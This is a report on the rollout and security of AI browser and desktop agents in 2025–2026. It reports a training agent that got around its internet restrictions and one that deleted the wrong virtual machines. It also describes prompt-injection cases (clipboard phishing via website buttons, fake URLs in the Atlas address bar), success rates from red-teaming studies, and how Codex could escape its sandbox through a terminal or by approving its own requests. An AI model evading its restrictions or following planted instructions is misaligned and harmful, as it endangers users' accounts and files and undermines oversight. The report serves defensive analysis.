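A day later, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted a more damaging attack. Android Authority's *OpenAI's Atlas browser has a security flaw* (2025) reports that he altered his own website so that every button silently copied a phishing link to the clipboard. If the agent clicked a button, the user might later paste the link into the address bar and reach a fake login page.

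This attack worked if the agent clicked a button, which is part of its normal work, without obeying any planted instruction. The link was in the page's code and never appeared in the text the agent read, so training the agent to distrust suspicious instructions wouldn't have helped. Pliny thought Atlas had "clearly been trained to recognize prompt injections" and that his attack worked because the agent couldn't see the link.

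On 28 October, six days after Pliny's post, OpenAI listed a change in its release notes that gave agent tasks a clipboard separate from the user's own. The timing suggests that the change was a response to the attack, but OpenAI gave no reason for it in the notes. If the separation works as described, the user can't end up pasting a link that the agent copied. Neither Pliny's post nor the press reports about it include a test of the change.

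The security company NeuralTrust published another attack on 24 October. Atlas uses one bar for both web addresses and requests to ChatGPT. The Hacker News' *ChatGPT Atlas Browser Can Be Tricked by Fake URLs* (2025) reports that Atlas could mistake text made to look like an address for a request from the user, which it trusted far more than text on a page. The attacker would still have to get the user to enter that text. OpenAI's release notes up to March 2026 list no fix, though OpenAI may have made one without listing it.

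Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, gave the company's public reply to the launch-week attacks in a post. He described training, overlapping safeguards and systems for blocking attack campaigns quickly, and called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem". Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, said the post had the most detail he had seen on the subject. When Nolan asked OpenAI for comment, the company referred her to the post.

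### How often attacks worked in academic tests

In *RedTeamCUA* (2025), Liao, Jones and colleagues at Ohio State University measured how often attacks succeeded on a test machine with copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site. They paired each of nine ordinary tasks, such as installing software with help from a forum, with each of 24 attacker's goals, such as deleting or leaking files. Four versions of each pair made 864 cases. They placed the attacks only in comments, messages and shared files, where an ordinary user could write.

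In the main test, each agent started on the page that contained the attack and went through every case three times. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once. Attacks succeeded in 42.9% of cases against the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and in 7.6% against Operator. The study probably tested the GPT-4o version of Operator, because the study first appeared in May 2025 and developers stayed on that version after that month's upgrade.

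The 7.6% rate applies only if the user stops Operator at every injection warning and at every confirmation request that concerns the attack. When the researchers simulated a user who approved everything, the rate rose to 30.9%. About three-quarters of the attacks that could have worked would therefore succeed unless the user stopped them. In Anthropic's study of coding approvals, testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If Operator's users were no more alert than that, the rate would be about 28%.

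The team also ran 50 cases from start to finish, so each agent had to reach the attack on its own. The team later added newer Claude models.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Runs that never reached the attack | Runs in which the agent identified the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, attentive user | 5 of 50 (10%) | 4 | 0 |
| Operator, user approves everything | 21 of 50 (42%) | 11 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25 of 50 (50%) | 15 | 0 |
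| Claude Opus 4 | 24 of 50 (48%) | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 50 (60%) | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38 of 46 (83%) | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 50 (50%) | 0 | 25 |

With an attentive user, injection warnings from Operator's separate monitor stopped 30 of the 50 attack runs, while the agent's own confirmation requests stopped only three.

Liao and colleagues warn that more capable agents may be easier to exploit because they are better at completing the attacker's task. The table only partly supports this. Sonnet 4.5 has a higher rate than 3.7 Sonnet, but 3.7 Sonnet often got lost before it reached the attack. Without those runs, its rate is 71%, compared with 60% for Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.5 did worse than both even on this basis, at 86%. Opus 4.6 identified half the attacks and followed the other half.

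These rates are far higher than a typical user would face. The researchers chose the 50 cases that had worked best against the agents in the main test, and they ran the Claude models without the safeguards of Claude in Chrome. In Anthropic's own browser test, 0.49% of attacks on Opus 4.6 worked without safeguards, about a hundredth of the rate here. The two tests differed in their attacks, tasks and setting, so both figures can be accurate.

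The study also gives some support to OpenAI's advice to keep instructions narrow, because attacks worked less often when the user's request was specific.

All of these attacks followed one fixed pattern, and later work suggests that this made the agents look safer than they were. *SIR* (2026) describes an automated attacker that draws general lessons from its failed attempts. It outperformed the original attacks against three agents in the same test environment. *Conartist* (2026) reports that another adaptive attacker improved over up to three attempts. One of its targets, Claude Sonnet 5.5, recognised injection risks and limited its actions in response.

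Results also vary widely between companies' models. On tasks involving legal filings and confidential correspondence, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found that planted instructions succeeded 9.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 66.2% against GPT-5.2, each running in its own company's agent-building toolkit. Getting the agent to send a confidential email to the wrong recipient was among the most successful attacks, working up to 88.2% of the time against GPT-5.2. The study did not test ChatGPT agent or Claude in Chrome, whose users had protections that the test left out.

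### The warning from the UK's cyber security agency

David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* on 8 December 2025 that developers may never fully mitigate prompt injection. OpenAI wrote much the same about Atlas two weeks later.

SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a name, and the database carries it out. Programmers can prevent it reliably by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts what comes next in a single stream of text.

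David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", a system with authority that someone without authority can trick into using it. He advises developers to assume that this will sometimes happen and to limit the damage:

- Use ordinary software, not another model, to restrict what the agent can do.
- When the agent reads a stranger's text, cut its privileges to what that stranger would be allowed to do.
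- Mark outside content as data, which makes attacks harder, but don't rely on lists of banned phrases, because attackers can always reword them.
- Log what the agent does and look for failed actions, since attackers usually need several tries.
- If the remaining risk is too high, don't use a language model for the task.

Rehberger, whom the post thanks for discussions, had used the kind of repeated attack on Operator that the advice on logging is meant to address. When an attempt failed, he waited, adjusted it and tried again. A company that followed up on his first failures might have stopped the later attempts.

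The rule on privileges would protect users most, but it would also make agents the least useful. An agent that has just read a stranger's email could no longer send messages or open private files, so it couldn't answer email. Chrome's origin lists and OpenAI's Safe Url are milder versions of the same idea, because they block certain destinations and leave the agent most of its abilities.

*OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a related objection to OpenAI's automated red teaming from Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido. He thought it could catch obvious failures but would leave open what an agent may do and whose instructions it should follow. OpenAI's tests against its own attacker don't settle those questions, since attacks that succeed less often can still do severe damage when they work.

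### What outsiders added, and what they couldn't see

The companies don't publish full lists of the attacks they tried, so outsiders can't prove that an internal test missed a particular one. The clearest apparent miss was in Comet, where Perplexity released a fix and Brave found within a day that it was incomplete.

Rehberger, Pliny and NeuralTrust all found weaknesses in how OpenAI's products handled actions and trust, beyond the model's willingness to obey a hostile page. Operator's confirmations did not cover typing, the agent in Atlas shared a clipboard with the user, and Atlas could treat an attacker's text in the address bar as the user's own. OpenAI's published injection tests mostly measured whether a model followed planted instructions. Such a test might have missed the clipboard attack, because the agent only clicked a button.

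The academic studies also tested competing agents against the same attacks, which the companies' own reports rarely do. Liao and colleagues measured how much of Operator's protection was lost when the user was not paying attention. OpenAI's system card for Operator includes no such figure.

In other respects, internal testers had the advantage. OpenAI's automated attacker could read the agent's full reasoning, whereas Rehberger had to guess what Operator was checking during the pauses of 20 seconds or more that sometimes preceded a warning. He suggested that OpenAI release at least part of the monitor so that others could evaluate it.

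Brave was building its own browser agent, so it had a commercial interest in its findings. Its dated record of tests and fixes is still more useful than a single video because it shows what happened after Perplexity responded.

### Attacks on real users

None of these disclosures, studies or news reports documents a confirmed attack that harmed a user of Operator, ChatGPT agent, Atlas, Comet or Claude in Chrome. The researchers attacked their own accounts or test machines. Readers of incident lists could conclude otherwise. For example, OECD's *Prompt Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI's Atlas Browser Exposes Users to Security Risks* (2025) classes the Atlas flaw as an "AI incident", a label for realised harm, because the vulnerability exists and someone could exploit it.

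Attempts to redirect browser agents, however, are common. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses pages that an unnamed, deployed browser agent had read on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. Several of the researchers work at Perplexity, so the study isn't independent. They started with about 1.1 million suspicious pages and had three AI models vote on each. The models classified 58,036 as containing a real attempt, about 150 a day. After further checks, 32,187 went into the published test set.

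A detector had flagged about 603,000 of the original pages, and the rest came from a search for telltale phrases. Even if the detector had caught every real attempt, only about one in ten of its alarms would have been correct. This fits the earlier estimate that most alarms from Operator's monitor would be false in ordinary browsing.

Most of these attempts were weak. When Chen and colleagues replayed them unchanged against seven models in a sandbox, they worked on 0.5–4% of tasks. An automated attacker that could rewrite each one up to 64 times succeeded on 31% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79–95% against the others. Attackers on the open web apparently haven't put that much effort into their injections yet, but those who do will fool current models much more often than the replayed attacks did.

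Judging by the success rates for each type of goal, roughly 70% of the sampled attacks tried only to change the agent's answer, for example what it told the user about a page. Attacks that required the agent to do something, such as send a message, were harder to carry out. Even rewritten versions succeeded on 8% of tasks against Sonnet 5 and 29% against GPT-5.5.

In about 74% of cases where a model followed a planted instruction, the same model flagged the page as an attack when researchers asked it about the page separately. This is a good reason to have a separate system check each page, even one built on the same model.

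The study counts attempts and doesn't establish what happened to the agent's users. Victims may also have little to report. In *Conartist*'s tests, agents usually completed the user's task even when the attack succeeded, so the user could have seen a normal result.

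## How were agents that control a whole desktop previewed in 2026?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave subscribers agents that can control the whole desktop, starting on Macs. Microsoft had begun testing one in Windows in November 2025. Like Comet and Claude in Chrome, these agents can reach any account that the user's browser is signed in to. They can also delete files from the disk, change settings and carry information between programs.

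### What changes outside the browser

Web services often let users undo an agent's mistakes. A mail service usually keeps deleted messages in a bin for a while, and an online document usually keeps its earlier versions. But a file on a laptop may exist in only one place, so if an agent overwrites it, the user needs a backup to get it back.

Browsers keep websites apart, and Google built Chrome's limits on its agent around that separation. Desktop programs, however, often share folders and a clipboard, and one program can open another. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* gives the example of a link in an email program, which may open in Chrome when Claude clicks it, even if the user never let Claude use Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening. Opening the link could be enough to leak any private text in the web address.

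Someone who lets an agent use a mail program to find one message gives it access to the whole mailbox. The agent works from screenshots, so it also sees any private information on the screen, including other people's.

Anthropic's Claude first looks for a connector, a direct link to a service such as Gmail or Slack, then tries a browser, and clicks through desktop programs only if neither will do. Anthropic says working through the screen is slower and more error-prone. In its Codex documentation, OpenAI similarly recommends a dedicated plugin if the program has one. Connectors should also be easier to restrict, because a company can make them read-only, while an agent working in a mail window could also delete messages.

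### Who could use each agent

| Agent | First release | First users | Regions left out | Default | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | January 2026 | Max subscribers, macOS | None named | User chooses the folders | 16 January: Pro; 23 January: Team and Enterprise; 10 February: Windows |
| Computer use in Cowork and Claude Code | 23 March 2026 | Pro and Max, macOS | None named | Off | 3 April: Windows; by November: Ultra plan |
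| Computer use in Codex | 16 April 2026 | Codex app users signed in with ChatGPT, macOS | European Economic Area (EEA), UK, Switzerland | Off until the user installs a plugin | 16 June: opened in those regions, on macOS and Windows |
| Computer use in the ChatGPT desktop app | 9 July 2026 | App open to every plan, including Free; macOS and Windows | None named | Off until the user installs a plugin | None confirmed |
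| Copilot Actions on local files | 17 November 2025 | Windows Insiders | EEA | Off until an administrator enables it | December 2025: consent for each agent; still an Insider preview in June 2026 |

### Claude Cowork

Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work, built on the same foundations as its coding agent, Claude Code. In the first version, the user chose a folder and Claude could read, edit and create files in it, for example to sort and rename everything in a downloads folder. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) records that every paid plan had the research preview before the end of January. Claude in Chrome had taken almost four months to reach all paid plans. Anthropic reported no test result as grounds for any of these expansions in access.

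Anthropic warned users at launch that Claude could take destructive actions, "such as deleting local files", if instructed to, and that it might misinterpret an instruction. It advised users to give Claude very clear guidance about such actions. The choice of folder limits how far a mistake can spread but doesn't protect the files inside, which are the ones the user wants Claude to work on.

In March 2026, Anthropic released a research preview that let Claude operate a user's whole desktop. It was for macOS only, according to the announcement reproduced in The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic’s Claude can now use your computer to finish tasks* (2026). Anthropic added Windows support eleven days later, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control* (2026). By November 2026, Anthropic called the feature a beta but still didn't offer it on Linux or to Team and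 Enterprise customers. Those customers had been using Cowork itself since January, and Anthropic gave no reason for leaving them out.

Claude's preview required less supervision than Operator, which had a watch mode. Claude keeps working while the user is away, as long as the computer stays awake. On recent versions of macOS, it works in background windows by default, so even a user at the desk may not see what it does. At launch, the feature worked with Dispatch, which lets a user continue one conversation with Claude across phone and desktop, according to Engadget's *Claude Code and Cowork can now use your computer*.

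Anthropic trains Claude to avoid transferring funds, changing or deleting files, and handling sensitive data when it uses the computer. But Anthropic also sells a product for reorganising files, so Claude has to judge which changes the user wanted. Anthropic says Claude may occasionally act outside these limits.

### Codex and the ChatGPT desktop app

OpenAI first offered desktop control to programmers. *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) describes several agents working on one Mac at the same time, each clicking and typing without interfering with the user's work. The agents could test an app or use software that has no API.

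Users in the EU and UK were to get computer use in Codex "soon", and OpenAI's documentation also excluded Switzerland and the rest of the EEA. OpenAI gave no reason for the delay. It made computer use available in all these places two months later, on 16 June according to *Codex CLI in Europe* (Vaughan, 2026). In the changelog entry for that release, *Now in Europe*, OpenAI said Codex's memory feature would be off by default there, so European privacy law may have contributed to the delay, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed this.

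OpenAI did give a partial reason for withholding another Codex feature, Chronicle, from the EU, UK and Switzerland. In a post that April, OpenAI (2026) said it was starting elsewhere "while we learn where it helps most and improve the experience". This explains why the release started small but not why Europe had to wait, and it doesn't apply to computer use.

On 9 July, OpenAI merged the Codex app into a new ChatGPT desktop app, available worldwide on every plan, including Free. OpenAI's earlier agents had all required a paid plan. Twelve weeks earlier, desktop control had been a Mac tool for programmers. More than a million people were already using Codex each week for work other than software development, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), so the audience had started to change before the merger.

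Unlike Atlas's agent, the new app supports downloads in browser tasks. Users can also include computer use in scheduled tasks, which may run unattended.

Users must install the Computer Use plugin before ChatGPT can operate other programs. On a Mac, they must also let it record the screen and control the computer. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes a settings page where users can choose which programs ChatGPT may use and withdraw permission later. A related feature, Computer History, lets ChatGPT recall earlier activity in selected apps and websites. It is off by default, and Business and Enterprise administrators must allow it before employees can turn it on.

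Administrators have separate switches for tasks that run in the cloud, tasks that run on the employee's own computer, and Codex. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, ChatGPT Work is on by default for members with the standard role in eligible workspaces. ChatGPT agent, by contrast, had been unavailable to employees until an administrator turned it on.

### Copilot Actions in Windows

Because Microsoft makes Windows, it could build limits on agents into the operating system. Its *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes an agent with its own user account, separate from the user's, so Windows can apply different rules to the agent and tell its actions apart from the user's. The agent works in its own desktop session, called an agent workspace, and has limited access to what the user is doing. Agents that integrate with Windows must also carry a digital signature from a trusted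 source, so that Microsoft can revoke and block a malicious one.

The first users were Windows Insiders, who test early versions of Windows. Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025) excluded the European Economic Area without giving a reason, and it is unconfirmed whether Microsoft has since lifted the exclusion. Only an administrator can turn on the experimental setting, which then applies to everyone who uses that computer.

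An agent in its own account can still damage the user's files. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) lists six folders that an agent can get permission to read and change: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. On many computers, these hold nearly all of the owner's important files. In the first preview, turning on the setting made all six available. From December 2025, newer preview builds asked for consent, and users could set each agent's access to always allow, ask every time or never allow. The choice covers all six folders together, so a user can't share Downloads and keep Pictures private this way.

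The separate account probably gives more protection against the theft of web accounts. Browsers normally store login sessions elsewhere in the user's profile, where the agent has no general access. The agent should therefore start without being signed in to the user's email or bank, unlike one that clicks in the user's own browser.

In June 2026 Microsoft developed the containment further with an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers. A developer declares the files and network connections an agent needs, and the system blocks everything else. Microsoft's *Build 2026* (2026) also announced that Windows 365 for Agents, which runs agents on PCs in Microsoft's cloud, fully separate from the user's machine, was generally available. The containers became generally available in October, according to *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence*, a forum's copy of a Microsoft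 post.

Copilot itself progressed more slowly. At its Ignite conference in November 2026, Microsoft presented "local actions", which will let Copilot find, move, copy and rename files on request. Microsoft had given the first Insiders much the same feature a year earlier. Vesti.bg's *Copilot става персонален и умен помощник в Windows* (2026) reports that local actions had yet to arrive, and Dinheiro Vivo's *Copilot ganha ‘mãos’ no Windows e Microsoft aperta controlo financeiro dos agentes* (2026) reports that they will need a Copilot+ PC, a computer with a special chip for running AI models.

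### Which safeguards were new?

| Safeguard | Claude's computer use | Computer use in Codex | Copilot Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | For each program | For each program, with an "always allow" option | For six personal folders, per agent |
| Blocked software | Trading and cryptocurrency programs by default; user can add others | Terminal programs and Codex itself | None named; agents need a trusted signature |
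| Separation from the user's desktop | None | None for desktop programs; sandbox settings cover direct file edits and commands | Separate account and session |
| Administrators | Not offered on Team or Enterprise | Separate switches in the later ChatGPT app | Must enable the feature |

Users grant Claude permission for each program, much as they did for each website in Anthropic's Chrome pilot. Anthropic also scans for prompt injection while Claude uses the computer, as it does in the Chrome extension. Claude in Chrome can now open financial sites, but on the desktop Anthropic still blocks trading and cryptocurrency programs by default. It advises users not to grant access to banking, healthcare and government programs.

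Operator had to ask for confirmation before a sensitive action, but OpenAI's documentation for Codex and Microsoft's description of Copilot Actions say only that the agent "may" ask. OpenAI also uses its Auto-review model to check important actions that go through connected tools and APIs, but its July announcement doesn't mention clicks in desktop programs.

OpenAI doesn't let Codex control terminals or its own app, where it could get around its safeguards, a problem browser agents mostly didn't have. Codex normally runs commands inside a sandbox, which limits what they can change. It could run the same commands outside the sandbox by typing them in a terminal window, and it might approve its own requests if it could click inside its own app. For similar reasons, it can't enter an administrator's password or accept the computer's security prompts. If OpenAI's software enforces these limits,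 they should hold even after an attacker has fooled the model.

Even with the sandbox, a change that Codex makes by clicking in another program may not appear in Codex's review pane. It appears there only after the program saves it to disk, and only if the file belongs to the project. A programmer who checks every edit in the pane could miss a changed setting in a different app.

Microsoft's separate account has no close counterpart in the consumer browser products and is more like the virtual machines that Anthropic recommended to developers in 2024. Microsoft chose a separate session over a full virtual machine because it was more efficient for common tasks. Anthropic's own desktop product doesn't follow that earlier advice: "computer use has no sandbox between Claude and your applications". The advice was for developers who could set up a spare machine, and a subscriber who wants help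 with the files on a laptop can't easily follow it.

### Tests and lost files

The three companies' launch posts and help pages for these features don't give an attack success rate or a count of mistakes. Anthropic got its 0% results for Claude in Chrome from browser tests, so they don't cover control of a whole desktop.

OpenAI's tests of its models are more relevant to file loss. In those tests, GPT-5.6 was slightly more likely than GPT-5.5 to overwrite a user's work. The ChatGPT desktop app, launched on the same day as GPT-5.6, used that model to control computers. The app gave desktop control to OpenAI's widest audience yet. The tests used coding workspaces, so they don't measure how often ChatGPT would damage a spreadsheet or a folder of photographs.

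The clearest documented case is still the one at OpenAI, where Sol cleared the wrong virtual machines. Anthropic's warning about deleted files describes a risk and reports no actual loss.

Microsoft has published a list of faults from its preview, none of which involves lost data. Windows wouldn't go to sleep while Copilot had an active conversation. Users who tried to shut down could see a warning that someone else was still using the PC and might lose unsaved work, because the agent had its own account and Windows counted it as another user. On some company computers, the agent's temporary profiles remained after it had finished. These faults are minor, but a user who learns to dismiss the shutdown warning could later dismiss it when another person really is logged in.

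### Did OpenAI's September pause affect customers?

In September 2026, OpenAI paused much of the work on its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company as saying the pause included "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)". Inference means running a model, so on a literal reading the pause could have switched off computer use for customers whose ChatGPT ran on GPT-6 Astra.

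There is no sign that the pause OpenAI announced interrupted customers' access to Astra. Days after the announcement, OpenAI launched dots, which run on Astra and use a browser. By late October, OpenAI was offering Astra in ChatGPT Work and Codex, and its guide to them did not mention a pause. The pause probably applied to OpenAI's internal work on unreleased models. A brief interruption for customers in late September is still possible, since neither the launch of dots nor the October guide shows which tools worked on each day.

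## Did the previews teach what they were meant to teach before access widened?

OpenAI and Anthropic gave similar reasons for starting small. Together they make an argument with four premises:

1. Laboratory tests miss how people really browse. When Anthropic began its Chrome pilot, it wrote that internal testing couldn't reproduce the requests people make, the websites they visit or the way malicious content appears in practice.
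2. Red teamers have to avoid causing real harm, so they may miss the worst cases. OpenAI gave its outside testers this advice for Operator. Its own staff, who tested a version without any safeguards, also had to step in before the agent did damage.
3. A small group limits the harm from anything the tests missed, and the company can monitor it closely.
4. The company uses what it learns to improve its safeguards before it lets more people in.

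If all four hold, a limited release is safer than a wide one and teaches more than further testing would. The fourth is the easiest for outsiders to check, because a company can publish what it learned and changed at each step.

According to Anthropic, its 2024 work on computer use trained Claude on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access. Developers could then use the same model on live websites.

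### Anthropic's argument for releasing early

Anthropic also argued that it was probably better to introduce computer use early and start dealing with its problems "before the stakes are too high". The company's AI Safety Levels set stricter precautions for models that could contribute to catastrophes. In October 2024 it judged that computer use mostly made it easier for Claude to apply skills it already had, so the model stayed at Level 2. Later models might need Level 3 or 4 safeguards, and computer use could make their risks worse.

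The argument depends on whether lessons from a weak model still apply to a stronger one. That is plausible for prompt injection, which remained the main security problem for every later agent. But some lessons became outdated quickly. The safeguards from the 2025 Chrome pilot lost most of their effect within three months, when Anthropic tested them against a better attacker.

Anthropic's reasoning also supports an early release, but not a wide one. Anthropic could have introduced computer use to a few hundred developers in 2024 and still found the problems while the stakes were low. Instead it opened the beta to every developer, asked for feedback through a form, and published no account of what it learned about safety from that feedback.

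### What 1,000 users can teach

A small preview limits both damage and the number of attacks the company sees. Suppose each of the 1,000 people in the Chrome pilot gave Claude one task a day, and each task took 50 screens. Claude would have processed about a million screens in the three weeks before Anthropic enlarged the group. If one screen in 100,000 contained an attack, Claude would have encountered about ten attacks, and roughly one would have succeeded at the 11.2% rate from Anthropic's tests.

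Anthropic could learn techniques it hadn't thought of from ten real attacks, but ten were too few to tell whether the true success rate was 2% or 20%. The one-in-100,000 figure is only an assumption, though attacks would have to be far more common to change this conclusion. A company needs a laboratory or a much larger group of users to measure resistance to injection.

A preview of this size is, however, well suited to measuring ordinary mistakes, provided that users report them or the company can detect them. OpenAI's figures for Operator imply about one serious error per 200 tasks when the agent asks for confirmation. At that rate, the same 21,000 tasks would produce about 105 serious errors, enough for a company to estimate how often they happen and see which kinds are most common. The companies published detailed injection rates from their laboratories but no mistake rates from their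 preview users.

### Willison's objection

Two days before the Chrome pilot began, Simon Willison predicted that the idea of an agentic browser extension was "fatally flawed" and that nobody could build one safely. He later argued that the 11.2% attack success rate Anthropic reported was still catastrophic, and that he could hardly imagine it being a good idea to release such a tool without completely reliable protection.

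His strict standard is reasonable because an attacker can send the same email to everyone. If all 1,000 pilot users had run Claude in autonomous mode and asked it to process an inbox containing an attack as effective as Anthropic's test cases, about 112 of them would have been victims. A safeguard that works 89% of the time can be worthwhile against accidents, but attackers can deliberately look for the 11% of cases where it fails.

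Willison also thought it unreasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about these risks. Anthropic's permissions relied on such decisions. The company advised users to start with trusted sites and keep in mind what data Claude could see, but a trusted site can still display a stranger's message, as every webmail service does.

Anthropic can fairly answer the objection to the 11.2% rate. That figure came from autonomous mode, which Anthropic didn't recommend, and the company also blocked financial sites and asked for testers without sensitive setups. Willison himself called its approach the most "open-eyed" he had seen. The risk was probably acceptable for 1,000 volunteers who had read the warnings.

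The objection that users are poor judges is harder to answer. Anthropic's study of coding approvals showed how much people miss, and the company largely conceded the point when it later responded by giving most approvals to a classifier. Unlike Willison, it thinks a model can do the checking. Its best results come close to his standard of complete protection, but only on attacks that red teamers had developed against an older model.

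### Are preview users like later users?

People who join a preview differ from the general public. Claude for Chrome required a Max subscription at $100 or $200 a month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025), and Operator required a $200 plan. Someone who pays that much for AI tools probably writes clearer instructions than a newcomer and notices sooner when an agent goes wrong. Error rates from this group could make the product look safer than it will be for everyone else.

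Anthropic made this worse by preferring testers without sensitive setups and advising against use on sites with financial, legal or medical information. These precautions were sensible, but they reproduce the problem with red teaming described in the second premise. If the preview excludes the cases where an error would do the most harm, the company learns little about them before it widens access.

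However, later users may differ less from preview users than the objection assumes. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which reviews studies of usage, reports that people in knowledge-intensive occupations account for most use of Comet's agent, and that adoption of AI agents and chatbots is higher in richer countries. If such people remain the main users of browser agents, a preview among well-paid professionals represents the eventual market fairly well. It would still miss a parent or small-business owner who tries the agent once because it comes with a cheaper plan.

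A company can also study newcomers directly, without a wide release. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) had 31 people think aloud while using Operator or Manus, another commercial agent, for two tasks each in an hour-long session. Most used chatbots often, but all were new to agents that carry out tasks in several steps. A study this small is likely to find common confusions but can easily miss rare errors. A problem that affects one person in ten has about a 96% chance of appearing among 31 people, while a mistake that happens once in 100 tasks has only about a 46% chance of appearing in 62 tasks.

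### Did rivals set the timetable?

A company that wants to learn before widening access has to be willing to wait while competitors launch. OpenAI apparently waited once. In January 2025, The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that concerns about prompt injection had delayed Operator. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, had recently criticised Anthropic for releasing its agent without proper safeguards. Futurism reported that some OpenAI employees were taken aback by Anthropic's "laissez faire" attitude.

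Nine months after Operator's launch, OpenAI and Anthropic had reversed positions on access. OpenAI opened Atlas's agent mode to three paid plans on the day the browser launched, while Anthropic still limited its extension to Max subscribers. Perplexity had made Comet free 19 days earlier. The timing is consistent with rivals pushing OpenAI to move faster, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed this, and months of experience with ChatGPT agent could also explain its confidence.

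When Anthropic announced the Chrome pilot, it referred to competitors, writing that browser agents were "already emerging", which made the work "especially urgent". Competition can be a reason for an early, narrow release, because a company that waits leaves people to use other agents and learns nothing from them, but it is a much weaker reason to widen access quickly.

### What the companies promised and what they published

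The table compares the condition each company had announced with the safety evidence it published when it widened access.

| Step | Announced condition | Evidence published at the time | Where the evidence came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator in more countries, February–March 2025 | OpenAI would widen access "as we learn and improve" | No safety figures known | n/a |
| Operator's abilities in ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Confidence in "safety and usability at scale" | Injection, confirmation and refusal tests | OpenAI's tests, informed by outside red teamers |
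| Claude for Chrome, 10,000 users and then the Max waitlist, September 2025 | Stronger safeguards; attack rates "much closer to zero" | No new attack rate | n/a |
| Claude for Chrome, all Max subscribers, November 2025 | Same | Attack rates of 1.4–2.4% | Anthropic's automated attacker |
| Claude in Chrome, all paid plans, December 2025 | Same | No new attack rate | n/a |
| Claude in Chrome, general release, 2026 | Same | Attack rates of 0–0.3% for the newest models | Attacks by professional red teamers |
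| Atlas agent mode, October 2025 | None, because it opened to three plans at once | Limits on the agent and a reference to ChatGPT agent's card | Tests of a different product |

No row contains a rate measured among preview users.

### Claude for Chrome

Anthropic had said that before making the extension "more widely available" it wanted to consider more kinds of attack and reduce attack success rates. Three weeks later it increased the number of users tenfold, to 10,000. Whether this contradicted that statement depends on whether 10,000 users counts as wide availability. Anthropic had also planned to expand gradually as its safety measures improved. It may have had better safeguards by mid-September, but it published nothing then that would let users check.

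The November expansion best matches the promise. Anthropic had named the measure it cared about and showed that the improved safeguards reduced it by about 80% compared with those at the pilot's launch. Because the same attacker tested both versions, the comparison is good evidence that the extension had become safer against that attacker.

The pilot was supposed to reveal which protections worked in real use, but in November Anthropic credited its progress to training on simulated web pages, better classifiers and expert red teamers. It gave no example of an attack that a pilot user had encountered and didn't mention what users had reported. Anthropic could have made all of these improvements without a pilot, although it may have used data from the pilot without saying so.

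Anthropic drew a clearer connection to real use at general release, when it listed "real-world monitoring" as one of three sources for the library of attacks it trains Claude against. That supports the fourth premise, since attacks from real use did reach the training data. How much they contributed is unknown. They may be only a few among thousands, and some may come from Anthropic's other products.

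In August 2025 Anthropic also said it would learn how people wanted to work with Claude in their browsers and use that to develop better permission controls. Its biggest later change to permissions was automatic approval, but its main published evidence for that change came from Claude Code, where the work and the risks differ from those in a browser.

### Operator and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI had said it wanted to learn quickly from a limited audience, and some of the lessons were supposed to be practical. For example, it was working with the City of Stockton in California to make it easier for residents to enrol in city services. In Operator's first two months, OpenAI expanded access twice, adding many more countries. It released its next safety results in May, after both expansions.

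Those results give little sign that OpenAI had learned from four months of real use. For risks specific to the product, such as prompt injection, OpenAI trained the new o3 version with "the same datasets and techniques" as the first version. It repeated the same confirmation and injection tests, left the monitor unchanged, and manually checked nine scenarios for leaks of private data. Repeating tests makes the two versions easier to compare but can't reveal problems that only users had encountered.

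OpenAI's own condition required it to be confident in the agent's safety at scale by July. The evidence was mixed. ChatGPT agent matched the o3 version of Operator on confirmations but did worse at resisting data theft and refusing risky financial tasks. OpenAI argued that its additional safeguards significantly reduced the risk. That may be true, since the injection tests measured only the model, not the monitors or the limits on the terminal. But OpenAI did not publish a test of the whole system, so readers had to trust its judgement that the safeguards made up for the weaker scores.

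The main lesson OpenAI attributed to Operator's users was that many of their requests suited deep research better, which concerned the product and not its safety. OpenAI also started a bug bounty to find risks in real use, which suggests it expected to learn about some of them only after the wider launch.

Safety didn't determine the exact timing either. Plus and Team users waited a few extra days because of "higher-than-expected demand", according to OpenAI's statement in BGR's *Demand For ChatGPT Agent Is So High* (2025). OpenAI's release notes recorded the August expansion to Enterprise and Edu customers in one sentence, with no safety results.

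Learning from users can also lead a company to loosen its safeguards. In the agent's system card, OpenAI wrote that it might revisit watch mode depending on its other safeguards and "what we learn from deployment". Users notice unnecessary pauses but rarely notice when a pause has prevented an attack, so a company that relies on complaints will hear mostly about how its safeguards inconvenience users.

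### Atlas

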